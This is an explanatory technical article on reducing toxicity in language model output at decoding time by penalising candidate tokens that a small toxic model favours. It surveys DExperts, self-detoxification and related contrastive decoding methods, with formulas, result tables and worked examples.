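# Detoxifying a language model's output by re-ranking its top-k next tokens with a toxic model

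## How the method works, in outline

Re-ranking with a toxic model reduces the toxicity of a language model's output without changing the model's weights. A second language model, the toxic model, is trained on toxic text and runs alongside the first, the base model. At every step, the toxic model scores the words that the base model might write next, and words with high scores become less likely to appear. The toxic model writes none of the output itself. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) described the method under the name "self-detoxification". *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) described a closely related method at about the same time.

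### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a prefix (the prompt and all the tokens generated so far) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If token $x$ has logit $u_x$, its probability is

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{u_x}}{\sum_y e^{u_y}}$$

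where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words. After the prefix "So long and thanks for", the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the gaps between logits matter: adding 5 to all four would change nothing, and the gap of 0.3 between the first two makes "all" about $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$ times as likely as "the".

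The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate step, called decoding, chooses one. Always taking the most probable token gives generic and repetitive text. Random sampling, which draws each token with the probability the model assigns to it, gives incoherent text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) traced this incoherence to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get drawn too often. Lowering the temperature (dividing all logits by a number below 1 before the softmax) reduces the tail's total probability but doesn't eliminate it.

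Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1. With k = 2, the toy example keeps "all" at 0.57 and "the" at 0.43. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the toy example keeps three words, because the first two probabilities, 0.44 and 0.33, add up to only 0.77, and the third, 0.15, brings the total to 0.92.

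The top-p set shrinks when the model is more certain and grows when it is less certain, while the top-k set stays the same size. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on one token, so k = 40 also includes 39 poor ones, and rescaling then raises their probabilities. After "She walked into the", hundreds of nouns would fit, but k = 40 excludes most of them. Holtzman and colleagues preferred top-p for this reason. Xu and colleagues built their method on top-k, and Liu and colleagues ran most of their experiments with top-p at 0.9, so re-ranking can be used with either.

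### Toxic text from harmless prompts

Most of this research takes its definition of "toxic" from Perspective API, a free scoring service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw has offered since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This is broader than hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as race or religion. In practice, a text counts as toxic if human raters or a classifier labeled it toxic. Liu and colleagues, for instance, put a comment in their toxic training set if at least half of its annotators had called it toxic. For model output, researchers nearly always use a classifier's toxicity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold.

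Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, and they describe it as the de facto standard despite serious doubts about what it measures. The service's last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the usual test set, RealToxicityPrompts, from 100,000 sentences of English web text. They drew 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity, cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic. The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and the classifier scores them all.

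Two numbers then summarise toxicity. Average maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more. Two other numbers help detect whether a method lowers toxicity by degrading the text. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another, usually larger, language model, and lower values indicate more fluent text. Distinct-n measures variety as the number of different n-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

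Gehman and colleagues found that five then-current models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, had toxicity probabilities between 0.44 and 0.60 on non-toxic prompts. This is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, so it can be near one half even when toxic continuations are rare. If every continuation of every prompt carried the same risk $r$, the toxicity probability would be $1 - (1 - r)^{25}$, which reaches one half when $r$ is about 2.7%. Real prompts differ in risk, so the true share of toxic continuations is higher than 2.7%, but the metric is not enough to calculate how much higher. Even a rate of 2.7% would be a problem for a product with millions of users.

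Newer models do better, mostly because of the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The problem now lies mainly with untuned models and with prompts that invite abuse. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) reports a toxicity probability of about 20% on non-toxic prompts for the untuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, against 2.6% and 4.7% for the instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral. With toxic prompts, the two tuned models still reached 63% and 79%. The paper describes this probability as an average over outputs, not the chance of at least one toxic output, so the 20% is not comparable with the one half above. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) tests only 1,199 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, because toxicity on the ordinary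 ones was already low.

### The steps

To produce one token, the method does the following.

1. Run the base model on the prefix and convert its logits into next-token probabilities, P.
2. Keep the k tokens with the highest P and set all others to zero. The tokens that remain are the candidate set.
3. Run the toxic model on the same prefix to get its own next-token probabilities, Q.
4. Give each candidate a new weight that falls as its Q rises, and divide the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1.
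5. Draw one candidate at random according to the new probabilities.
6. Add it to the prefix and go back to step 1, until the base model produces its end-of-text token or the text reaches a set length.

Step 4 does not specify how much P still influences the result. Several formulas are in use, and in some of them P only determines which tokens enter the candidate set.

Liu and colleagues illustrate what the toxic model adds with the prefix "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" and two possible next tokens, "her" and "his". Neither word is rude, but a model trained on toxic text puts more weight on "her" because in such text the sentence tends to go on to violence. Step 4 therefore shifts probability from "her" to "his". A list of forbidden words could not do this. When Gehman and colleagues blocked profanity, slurs and swearwords in GPT-2's output, the toxicity probability on non-toxic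 prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.43.

Re-ranking here means changing each candidate's probability in the random draw at step 5. The term can mislead because Xu and colleagues took it from recommender systems, where one model picks a shortlist of products or films and a second puts it in a better order for the customer. In this method, the order itself has no effect. In the example, "her" may drop from the most probable candidate to the fifth and still be drawn now and then, and every probability can change while the order stays the same. The method lowers the rate of toxic tokens but rules out a candidate only if the weighting formula reduces its probability to zero.

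The order of steps 2 and 4 matters. A toxic model gives low probability to almost everything in the vocabulary, including slurs that don't fit the sentence, foreign words and stray punctuation. Rewarding low Q across the whole vocabulary would therefore reward nonsense. Truncating first limits the choice to tokens that ordinary top-k sampling could also have produced. Xu and colleagues call this a guarantee of quality, though "guarantee" is a strong word for it.

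The two models must share a vocabulary so that the toxic model's scores correspond to the candidate tokens. Generating each token also requires running two models instead of one, so a small toxic model is preferable. Xu and colleagues paired GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, with a toxic model built from GPT-2 Small.

### Where the method came from

Xu and colleagues first asked whether the choice of decoding method in ordinary sampling affects how toxic the output is. They had GPT-2 Large and another model, CTRL, continue 5,000 creative-writing prompts and 5,000 of the most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. On the writing prompts, a larger k gave more toxic text, which suggests that the toxic tokens were in the tail of the distribution. On the toxic prompts, a larger k gave less toxic text because the toxic tokens were among the most probable ones. Truncating the tail can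 therefore reduce toxicity on the writing prompts, but it increases toxicity on the toxic prompts. The method uses the toxic model to distinguish between the most probable candidates.

DExperts uses nearly the same method. It also truncates the base model's distribution first, then lowers the probability of tokens to which a toxic model, called an anti-expert, assigns high probability. Xu and colleagues name three differences. Their paper has more experiments on the factors that affect toxicity. They trained their toxic model on text that GPT-2 generated from toxic prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on an outside collection of human comments. They also discuss at more length the trade-off between quality and toxicity, and how detoxification affects mentions of minority groups.

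Of the differences listed, only the source of the toxic text is a difference in the method itself. Another difference that probably matters as much is that DExperts normally uses a third model, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments, and steers the output by the contrast between the expert's and anti-expert's predictions. Liu and colleagues also tested a version without the expert, which is closer to self-detoxification.

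The two papers' main results can't be compared directly, because their evaluations also differ. Liu and colleagues used 10,000 non-toxic prompts and the 25-continuation metrics. Xu and colleagues report the average toxicity score over single continuations of up to 200 tokens, and use the mean of Distinct-1 and Distinct-2 to check quality automatically.

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, classifies DExperts as contrastive decoding, a family of methods that score tokens by the difference between two models' predictions. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer member of the family, Soft Contrastive Decoding. Like DExperts, it uses a small toxic model to make tokens less likely, but only tokens to which the toxic model gives more probability than the base model does. Shao and colleagues use it for a different purpose,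 to rewrite toxic training data before training other models on it.

### Why act at decoding time

An alternative to re-ranking is to train the base model on cleaner text, which works to a degree. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 non-toxic documents and reduced its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.23. This takes modest computation for a small model like GPT-2, but Liu and colleagues note that most researchers lack the resources to do it for the largest models. Saglam and Kalogerias add that the training may need to be repeated whenever the model or the safety target changes. Re-ranking requires training only the small toxic model, which can be replaced if the definition of harmful text changes, while the base model stays the same.

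The other practical reason is that re-ranking needs only the top candidates and their probabilities from the base model, not its weights. Liu and colleagues showed that this is enough by steering a version of GPT-3 through a commercial API that returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

Filtering toxic text out of the base model's training data can make the model harder to detoxify later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on the same clean web text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic when left untreated. But when Li and colleagues steered the models' internal activations during generation, those trained on a moderate share of 4chan text became less toxic than the one trained only on clean text. This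 kind of steering differs from re-ranking, so the result applies here only by analogy, but it counts against the assumption that the cleanest training data must give the cleanest output.

Shao and colleagues disagree, objecting that decoding-time methods can degrade the text and that they leave what the model has learned about toxic language in place. The second objection is true of re-ranking, since switching off steps 3 and 4 restores the model's original behavior. The method can therefore protect the users of a service whose operator runs the decoding, but it has no effect when someone downloads the weights and samples from them directly. Retraining has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that alignment training bypasses the mechanism that produces toxic text rather than erasing it, and that the mechanism is easy to reactivate.

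Inference-time methods work in principle with most models of the current design, which Wang and colleagues list as an advantage, but the components built for one model may not work with another. Saglam and Kalogerias compared DExperts with other methods on GPT-2 only, because the DExperts helper models were made for GPT-2 and using the method with Llama, Gemma or Qwen would have meant training new ones.

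## How the toxic model is made

Ideally, the toxic model would differ from the base model only in giving toxic tokens more probability. Re-ranking penalizes whatever the toxic model favors, so if that model also differs in style, subject matter or general ability, re-ranking will alter harmless text too. Some methods fine-tune a separate model on toxic text, while others get toxic predictions from the base model itself.

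### Fine-tuning on toxic text

Fine-tuning continues a model's ordinary next-token training on a new set of texts. For the toxic texts, Xu and colleagues reused all 130,000 documents that GPT-2 Large had written for the 5,000 toxic prompts in their decoding experiments. This saved computation and gave more varied text, because different decoding settings produce different patterns.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on the documents until training converged. When this toxic model continued ordinary creative-writing prompts by random sampling, its output had an average toxicity score of 0.592. GPT-2 Large scores about 0.21 on such prompts with top-k sampling, and GPT-2's training text averages 0.133.

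Xu and colleagues present this as detoxification without outside supervision. It needs no toxic corpus, but it does need toxic prompts, which they chose by their Perspective API scores. Human judgments of toxicity therefore still enter the method through that classifier. They also tested the method on the same 5,000 prompts, so the toxic model had already been trained on GPT-2's continuations of the test prompts. This overlap may make the method look more effective on toxic prompts than it is, but it doesn't affect the results on writing prompts.

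Liu and colleagues trained their toxic model on about 160,000 comments (10 million tokens) that people had written and annotators had labeled toxic. The comments came from a public data set that Jigsaw released for a competition. One pass through them on a single GPU took 18 minutes for GPT-2 Small and 1 hour 37 minutes for GPT-2 Large. The non-toxic expert took much longer to train (almost 15 hours for GPT-2 Large) because it used 1.4 million comments that no annotator had called toxic.

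The expert helps separate toxicity from the style of the training text. Online comments are short, informal and opinionated whether or not they are toxic, so a model trained on toxic comments learns that style along with the toxicity. An expert trained on non-toxic comments learns the same style, so the two models differ mostly in toxicity. When Liu and colleagues removed the expert and contrasted the toxic model with the base model instead, the output became less fluent and less varied, which they attributed to the weaker contrast.

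Another way to avoid a mismatch in style is to take the toxic text from the kind of data the base model trained on. In *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, Park and Rudzicz (2022) started from OpenWebText, an open re-creation of GPT-2's training data. They scored a random third of it (16.8 gigabytes) with Perspective API and made one set from the most toxic 5% of documents (average score 0.56) and another from the most toxic 2% (average score 0.66). They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 Small on each set for three passes.

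The larger, milder set worked better. On 1,225 prompts that had drawn toxic text from every model in an earlier test, untreated GPT-2 Small wrote a toxic continuation 38.9% of the time. The toxic model trained on the top 5% lowered this to 29.5%, and the one trained on the top 2% lowered it to 32.0%. When the base model had first been trained on non-toxic documents, the top 2% model did better, by less than half a percentage point. Park and Rudzicz conclude that no single size or toxicity level is best for the corpus.

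Their recipe depends on Perspective API even more than the one using self-generated text does, because the classifier directly selects the training documents. Anyone repeating either recipe after the service closes will need a different classifier.

### How little toxic text is enough

Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of training text, using five sizes from 40,960 tokens (about 650 comments) to 10.24 million (nearly all of their toxic comments). For each size, they trained an expert and an anti-expert and used the pair to steer GPT-2 Large on 1,000 prompts.

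Training on the smallest set took about three minutes. Re-ranking with the resulting model reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.527 to about 0.36, the same level as GeDi, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. Training on more text reduced toxicity further.

The figure of 650 comments covers only the toxic model's training data. The expert was trained on an equally small set of non-toxic comments, so the result used two models and about twice as much text. Liu and colleagues didn't test a toxic model trained on 650 comments without an expert. It would probably do worse, because nothing would cancel out the style of the comments.

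Still, the amount of fine-tuning data is very small. It is probably enough because GPT-2 had already learned to produce toxic text from its web training data, so fine-tuning only has to make that text more probable. Someone concerned about a particular kind of harm could label several hundred examples of it and train a toxic model the same day.

### Getting toxic predictions from the base model

A second set of weights may be unnecessary if the base model can already write toxic text. In *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) present DetoxiGen, which keeps the base model's weights fixed and learns 100 "virtual tokens" to put in front of the text. A language model turns every token into a vector before processing it, and a virtual token is a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. Training adjusts the 100 vectors until the base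 model, with these vectors in front, predicts toxic comments as well as possible. The training data are the same roughly 160,000 toxic comments that Liu and colleagues used, with no non-toxic ones.

Each virtual token in GPT-2 Large is a vector of 1,280 numbers, so the toxic version's 100 virtual tokens add only 128,000 numbers to the model's 774 million. To generate a token, the model runs once on the plain prefix to give P and once with the virtual tokens in front to give Q. Using the same weights for both runs saves memory but not computation, because the second run takes about as much computation as the first. A separate GPT-2 Small would need less computation.

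A written instruction can replace the learned vectors and needs no training. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) puts a sentence before the prefix to announce toxic text. The sentence consists of "The following text contains", a description such as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", and a colon. The model's next-token probabilities given this sentence and the prefix serve as Q.

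Schick and colleagues give several reasons for asking the model for toxic text rather than for harmless text, which would need no comparison. Two of them concern how models respond to a request for harmless text. Language models of the time often handled negation badly. A sentence such as "The following text is not racist" also brings up the topic of racism, since nobody would say it about a remark on the weather, and so it shifts the probability of every word. Asking for toxic text and penalizing only the words that become more probable doesn't change the other words' probabilities relative to one another.

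The instruction works only if the model interprets the description correctly. To test this, Schick and colleagues gave models a text, asked whether it contained a given kind of toxicity, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". GPT-2 Small did no better than chance on any of the six kinds. GPT-2 XL agreed with Perspective API 72.7% of the time, and the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 agreed 87.3% of the time. When the question asked only about "toxic language" without defining it, the smaller models did no better than chance.

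Answering questions about toxicity seems harder than continuing a text in a toxic style, though. When Park and Rudzicz tried the written instruction on GPT-2 Small, the share of toxic continuations fell from 38.9% to 31.7%. That was not much worse than the 29.5% they got by fine-tuning on toxic documents.

Each kind of toxicity needs its own instruction and its own run of the model, so covering six kinds takes seven runs per token. Replacing the full descriptions with short keywords such as "rude" or "hateful" gave worse results. Schick and colleagues tested only models without assistant training. An assistant trained to refuse abusive requests might respond to the instruction by starting to refuse, and re-ranking would then penalize the words of that refusal.

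Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, avoid even the second run. A language model passes the prefix through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2 7B), and normally only the last layer's output becomes next-token probabilities. Applying the same final step to an earlier layer shows what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. DSCD uses this to build a toxic signal from three layers:

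- The toxic layer is the one where the model's internal states differ most between a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question.
- The safety layer is the one whose predictions differ most from those of the toxic layer.
- The hallucination layer is the one whose predictions differ most from those of the last layer.

The method picks the safety and hallucination layers again for every token. It then adds the toxic and hallucination layers' probabilities, subtracts the safety layer's, and uses the result in place of Q. The result can be negative for some tokens, so it isn't strictly a probability distribution.

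DSCD's more precise mode needs a safe and an unsafe answer to each question to locate the toxic layer, which is impractical for a live service. The faster mode uses a layer chosen in advance, the one most often identified as toxic: layer 28 of 32 for Llama 2 7B Chat, 31 of 32 for Mistral 7B and 27 of 28 for Qwen2 7B. In two of the timings, it added about 5% to Mistral 7B's running time and 16% to Qwen2 7B's.

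It is less clear whether the "toxic layer" has much to do with toxicity. Each layer adds to the output of the one before it, so differences between any two answers tend to accumulate, and a search for the largest difference may pick a late layer whatever the answers are about. When Dong and colleagues applied the full method to Llama 2 7B Chat, the average rate of safe answers to adversarial questions rose from 57.5% to 65.9%. When they reversed the signal, which should have made the answers clearly more harmful, the rate fell only from 57.5% to 56.5%.

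On a single prompt meant to elicit a swearword, the method cut the average probability of toxic tokens by 48.7%, and reversing the signal raised it by 11.2%. The signal seems to track toxicity to some extent, but part of the benefit may come from something else. The main tests also gave chat models harmful requests, which is a different problem from toxic continuations of ordinary text.

### Which sizes go together

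A small toxic model slows generation less than a large one. In Liu and colleagues' tests, generating 20 tokens took 0.09 seconds with GPT-2 Large alone, 0.19 seconds with a small expert and anti-expert, and 0.33 seconds with large ones.

Niu and colleagues paired every size of GPT-2 with every size of toxic model and tested each pair on 1,000 prompts. The table gives average maximum toxicity, with perplexity in parentheses. Bold marks the pairs in which the base model and the toxic model share weights.

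| Base model | No toxic model | Small toxic model | Medium toxic model | Large toxic model | XL toxic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.511 (49.9) | **0.264 (60.5)** | 0.306 (76.8) | 0.318 (82.9) | 0.330 (91.0) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.514 (36.9) | 0.338 (38.4) | **0.280 (39.7)** | 0.313 (51.0) | 0.331 (58.6) |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.499 (25.1) | 0.340 (25.8) | 0.322 (27.6) | **0.254 (27.5)** | 0.314 (37.1) |
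| GPT-2 XL | 0.508 (18.2) | 0.352 (18.5) | 0.339 (18.8) | 0.313 (19.8) | **0.278 (19.8)** |

For every base model, toxicity is lowest when the toxic model is built on the same weights. Niu and colleagues suggest that two such models make more compatible predictions. Among pairs of base and toxic models, toxicity is highest when GPT-2 XL is paired with GPT-2 Small, which is about one-twelfth its size, but even this pair reduces toxicity from 0.508 to 0.352.

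They also write that shared weights give the best perplexity for each base model, but their own GPT-2 results contradict this. The smallest toxic model always gives the lowest perplexity, and it is the shared one only when the base model is GPT-2 Small. For the larger base models, a small toxic model removes less toxicity but does less damage to fluency. A toxic model much larger than the base model is a poor choice for both toxicity and fluency. GPT-2 Small is more toxic with the XL toxic model than with its own toxic version, and its perplexity rises from 49.9 to 91.0.

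The pattern is weaker for Llama 2. Shared weights again gave the lowest average maximum toxicity at all three sizes. But for the 70-billion-parameter base model, the score was only slightly lower with shared weights (0.277) than with a 7-billion-parameter toxic model (0.295), and the toxicity probability was 0.157 with either. The smaller toxic model made the text less fluent, with a perplexity of 29.7 compared with 26.6 for shared weights.

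Liu and colleagues found no such penalty for a small toxic model. With GPT-2 Large as the base model, a small expert and anti-expert reduced average maximum toxicity to 0.302, slightly lower than the large pair's 0.314, though perplexity was higher (38.2 against 32.4). The expert probably explains why their result differs from DetoxiGen's. A small model's predictions differ from a large model's in many ways unrelated to toxicity. Most of these differences cancel out when the expert and anti-expert are the same size, but they remain in DetoxiGen because it has no expert.

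Shao and colleagues report the most pessimistic result on size. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B on a collection of hate speech and used it as the toxic model for Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They instructed the base models to rewrite hateful posts in harmless language. The toxic model clearly helped the 3B model, but with the 7B model it was "nearly ineffective" and made the text slightly worse.

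The size gap may not be the main cause. The 7B model is 14 times as large as its toxic model, but GPT-2 XL is 12 times as large as GPT-2 Small, and the toxic model still removed almost a third of the toxicity in that pair. The task was also different. Larger Qwen models were better at removing toxicity in these rewrites, and the differences between methods shrank, so the toxic model may have had little left to remove. The result is a reason to test a small toxic model before relying on it with a large base model, but it doesn't show that such pairs always fail.

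### Why the vocabularies must match

Suppose the base model has a single token for an insult and the toxic model splits the same word into three tokens. The toxic model then has no single probability for the whole word, and its probability for the first token also covers every other word that begins with that token.

Recipes that reuse the base model avoid this problem. For the others, the toxic model usually comes from the same family as the base model, as with the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models above. Liu and colleagues could steer GPT-3 with helper models built from GPT-2 because the two shared a vocabulary.

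Niu and colleagues propose that models with different vocabularies could use only their shared tokens, but leave this for later work. The toxic model would then not affect candidates outside the shared set. Even a shared token could have different roles in the two models. If one model writes "hero" as "her" plus "o" and the other has a single token for "hero", only the first model's probability for "her" includes cases where the word is "hero".

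### What the toxic model fails to cover

A toxic model gives high probability only to the kinds of toxic text it has learned. It gives other toxic words either the probability it would give ordinary text or a low probability. A low probability can be worse than having no toxic model, because a formula that rewards low Q makes those words more likely to appear.

Shao and colleagues measured this by category. They trained their toxic model on hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They then had the 3B model rewrite hateful posts with and without the toxic model, trained GPT-2 XL on each set of rewrites, and measured how toxic GPT-2 XL then was. Using the toxic model lowered toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.26 on the four trained categories, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 on disability, which was not in its training data. Some of this gap comes from the rewritten posts,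 which also covered only the four categories, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of leaving disability out of the toxic model's training. The drop on disability suggests that part of the effect carries over to a new target.

Park and Rudzicz's results were similarly uneven. They chose training documents by overall toxicity score. Using the better of their two toxic models reduced the share of continuations containing insults by about 27%, threats by 12%, and flirtation by only 4%. Documents with high toxicity scores probably contain many insults and little flirtation.

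A written instruction can name a kind of harm for which no one has collected examples, but the model must already have learned about that harm. Schick and colleagues applied their method to three models that fill in missing words, and tested whether the models preferred stereotyped sentences to less stereotyped ones. The method reduced the overall preference in all three but increased it for sentences about sexual orientation. Schick and colleagues suggest that the instruction was a poor fit for these sentences because both sentences in a pair could be discriminatory.

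RoBERTa, whose training data probably contained the most biased text, improved the most. Schick and colleagues suspect that this exposure helped it recognize bias. If they are right, a base model trained only on carefully cleaned text would be bad at predicting toxic text, and its toxic model would need examples of toxic text from elsewhere.

Users sometimes want narrow coverage. Schick and colleagues give the example of a crime writer who may want to keep violent language but suppress other kinds of toxic text. The writer can do this with written instructions by leaving out the one about violence, whereas with a fine-tuned toxic model, someone would have to remove the violent examples from the training text and train the model again.

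## How the candidates are scored

Written in terms of P and Q, most of the published formulas for weighting the candidates are either power rules, which divide by Q, or subtraction rules, which subtract it. They look more different than they are because some papers use logits and others use probabilities, and several use α for different things. A few methods change the scores of only the tokens that the toxic model prefers (Q > P).

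### Power rules

A power rule gives each candidate the weight $P^a / Q^b$. The exponent $a$ sets how much the base model's probability $P$ counts in a token's favor, and $b$ sets how much the toxic model's probability $Q$ counts against it.

Papers usually write this as a subtraction of logits. A token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Multiplying logits by $a$ therefore raises probabilities to the power $a$, and subtracting one model's logits from another's divides the probabilities. With $u$ for the base model's logits and $v$ for the toxic model's,

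$$\text{softmax}(a u - b v) \;\propto\; \frac{P^a}{Q^b}$$

The constants cancel when the weights are divided by their sum. For the same reason, rescaling P and Q after truncation makes no difference.

Xu and colleagues use softmax(−v + αu), so $a$ = α and $b$ = 1. A larger α means weaker control in their formula, the reverse of the usual convention. They set α to 0 in all their experiments to get the most control over toxicity, which leaves the weight $1/Q$. P then only determines which k tokens become candidates, so the base model's first choice has no advantage over its fortieth.

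Xu and colleagues don't make clear whether $u$ and $v$ are logits or probabilities. They call them "logits" just before the formula and "output token distributions" just after it. If $v$ were a probability, the weight at α = 0 would be $e^{-Q}$, which ranges only from 1 down to 0.37. A token with probability 1 under the toxic model would keep more than a third of the weight of a token with probability 0, so the draw would be close to uniform. They are probably logits, because the paper defines $u$ that way earlier, but it names no code release that could confirm this.

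The version of DExperts without an expert has $a$ = 1 + α and $b$ = α. Liu and colleagues set α to 2, which gives $P^3/Q^2$. Their formula at α = 1 and Xu and colleagues' formula at α = 2 both give $P^2/Q$, though neither paper reports its main results at that setting.

In full DExperts, with $P^+$ for the non-toxic expert's probability, the weight is

$$P \left(\frac{P^+}{Q}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Replacing $P^+$ with P gives the version without an expert.

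Power rules are also used outside detoxification. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) scores tokens by $P/Q$, where Q comes from a much smaller "amateur" model with no special training in toxicity. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so penalizing tokens the small model rates as likely improves the large model's text. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) changed the weight to $P(P/Q)^\beta$, which has the same exponents as DExperts without an expert. O'Brien and Lewis usually set β to 0.5, and Shao and colleagues use that setting as the standard contrastive decoding baseline for their own method. Dong and colleagues build a toxic signal from the base model's own layers and subtract the signal's log-probabilities from the model's, which is equivalent to scoring by $P/Q$.

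### An example with four candidates

Suppose the prefix is "My new boss is" and truncation has left four candidates: "kind", "great", an insult, and a word that barely fits the sentence. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.02, and the toxic model gives them 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.005. Neither set adds to 1 because both models also give probability to tokens outside the candidate set. The table shows each candidate's chance of being drawn.

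| Weight | "kind" | "great" | Insult | Awkward word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ (no toxic model) | 0.435 | 0.326 | 0.217 | 0.022 |
| $1/Q$ | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.916 |
| $P/Q$ | 0.387 | 0.194 | 0.032 | 0.387 |
| $P^{1.5}/Q^{0.5}$ | 0.580 | 0.307 | 0.084 | 0.029 |
| $P^2/Q$ | 0.682 | 0.256 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| $P^3/Q^2$ | 0.806 | 0.151 | 0.003 | 0.040 |

Every rule makes the insult much rarer, but $1/Q$ gives nearly all the probability to the awkward word. That word is a poor continuation of the sentence, toxic or not, so the toxic model gives it a low probability, and $1/Q$ is high whether a token is improbable only in toxic text or in any text.

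Dividing P by Q only partly corrects for this. The awkward word now ties with "kind", because each is four times as likely under the base model as under the toxic model. But "kind" is 20 times as likely as the awkward word under the base model, and $P/Q$ discards that information. Multiplying by P again, which gives $P^2/Q$, restores it.

The last row shows a side effect of strong control. The base model gives the harmless words "kind" and "great" probabilities in a ratio of 4 to 3, but $P^3/Q^2$ raises this to 16 to 3 because the toxic model gives "great" slightly more probability than "kind". If this happens at every step, harmless text becomes less varied, which may be part of why DExperts lost variety without its expert.

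The expert can prevent this. Suppose it gives "kind" a probability of 0.30, "great" 0.45, the insult 0.05 and the awkward word 0.005. Both the expert and the toxic model make "great" 1.5 times as likely as "kind", perhaps because people use "great" more often in online comments of all kinds. With α = 2, the final probabilities are 0.569 for "kind", 0.427 for "great", 0.0002 for the insult and 0.003 for the awkward word. The ratio of "kind" to "great" is back to 4 to 3, and the insult is less likely than under any rule in the table.

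### When the two models agree

For most tokens in ordinary text, the toxic model provides little extra information. For example, after "unic", both models give "orn" a high probability. A good scoring rule would leave the base model's probabilities unchanged in such cases.

Take ten candidates, one with a probability of 0.99 and nine with 0.001 each, and let the toxic model give every one of them exactly the same probability as the base model. The likely token's chance of being drawn is then:

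- 0.011% with $1/Q$
- 10% with $P/Q$
- 99.1% with $P^2/Q$, the same as with ordinary top-k sampling

When both models give the right token a probability close to 1, weighting by $1/Q$ almost always picks a wrong token. Weighting by $P/Q$ in the same case gives all ten candidates a weight of 1, so the draw is uniform.

When Q equals P, the weight $P^a/Q^b$ becomes $P^{a-b}$. This leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged only if $a - b = 1$, unless all the candidates are equally probable, in which case the exponents make no difference. DExperts without an expert satisfies $a - b = 1$ at every strength, as does O'Brien and Lewis's version. Xu and colleagues' formula satisfies it only at α = 2, but they used α = 0.

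Separating the weight into two factors shows what the difference between the exponents does:

$$\frac{P^a}{Q^b} = P^{\,a-b}\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{b}$$

The second factor compares the two models. The first is unrelated to toxicity and, when $a$ is greater than $b$, has the same effect as dividing the base model's logits by a temperature of $1/(a-b)$. Setting $a-b$ to 2 makes likely tokens even more likely, and setting it to 0 removes the base model's preferences. With $1/Q$, $a-b$ is −1, which reverses those preferences, so the least probable candidate gets the highest weight whenever the models agree. O'Brien and Lewis say they chose the exponents 1 + β and β because they wanted separate settings for the strength of the penalty and the temperature.

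Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, arrive at the condition from another direction. They look for the distribution that is as close as possible to some models' predictions and as far as possible from others', using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If closeness to P has weight 1 and distance from Q has weight λ, their theorem gives

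$$P^{\,1/(1-\lambda)} \big/ \, Q^{\,\lambda/(1-\lambda)}$$

These exponents always differ by 1. For example, λ = 0.6 gives $P^{2.5}/Q^{1.5}$. The theorem holds only when the sum of the weights is positive, which here means λ must be below 1. The rules $P/Q$ and $1/Q$ correspond to sums of 0 and −1, so neither solves a problem of this kind.

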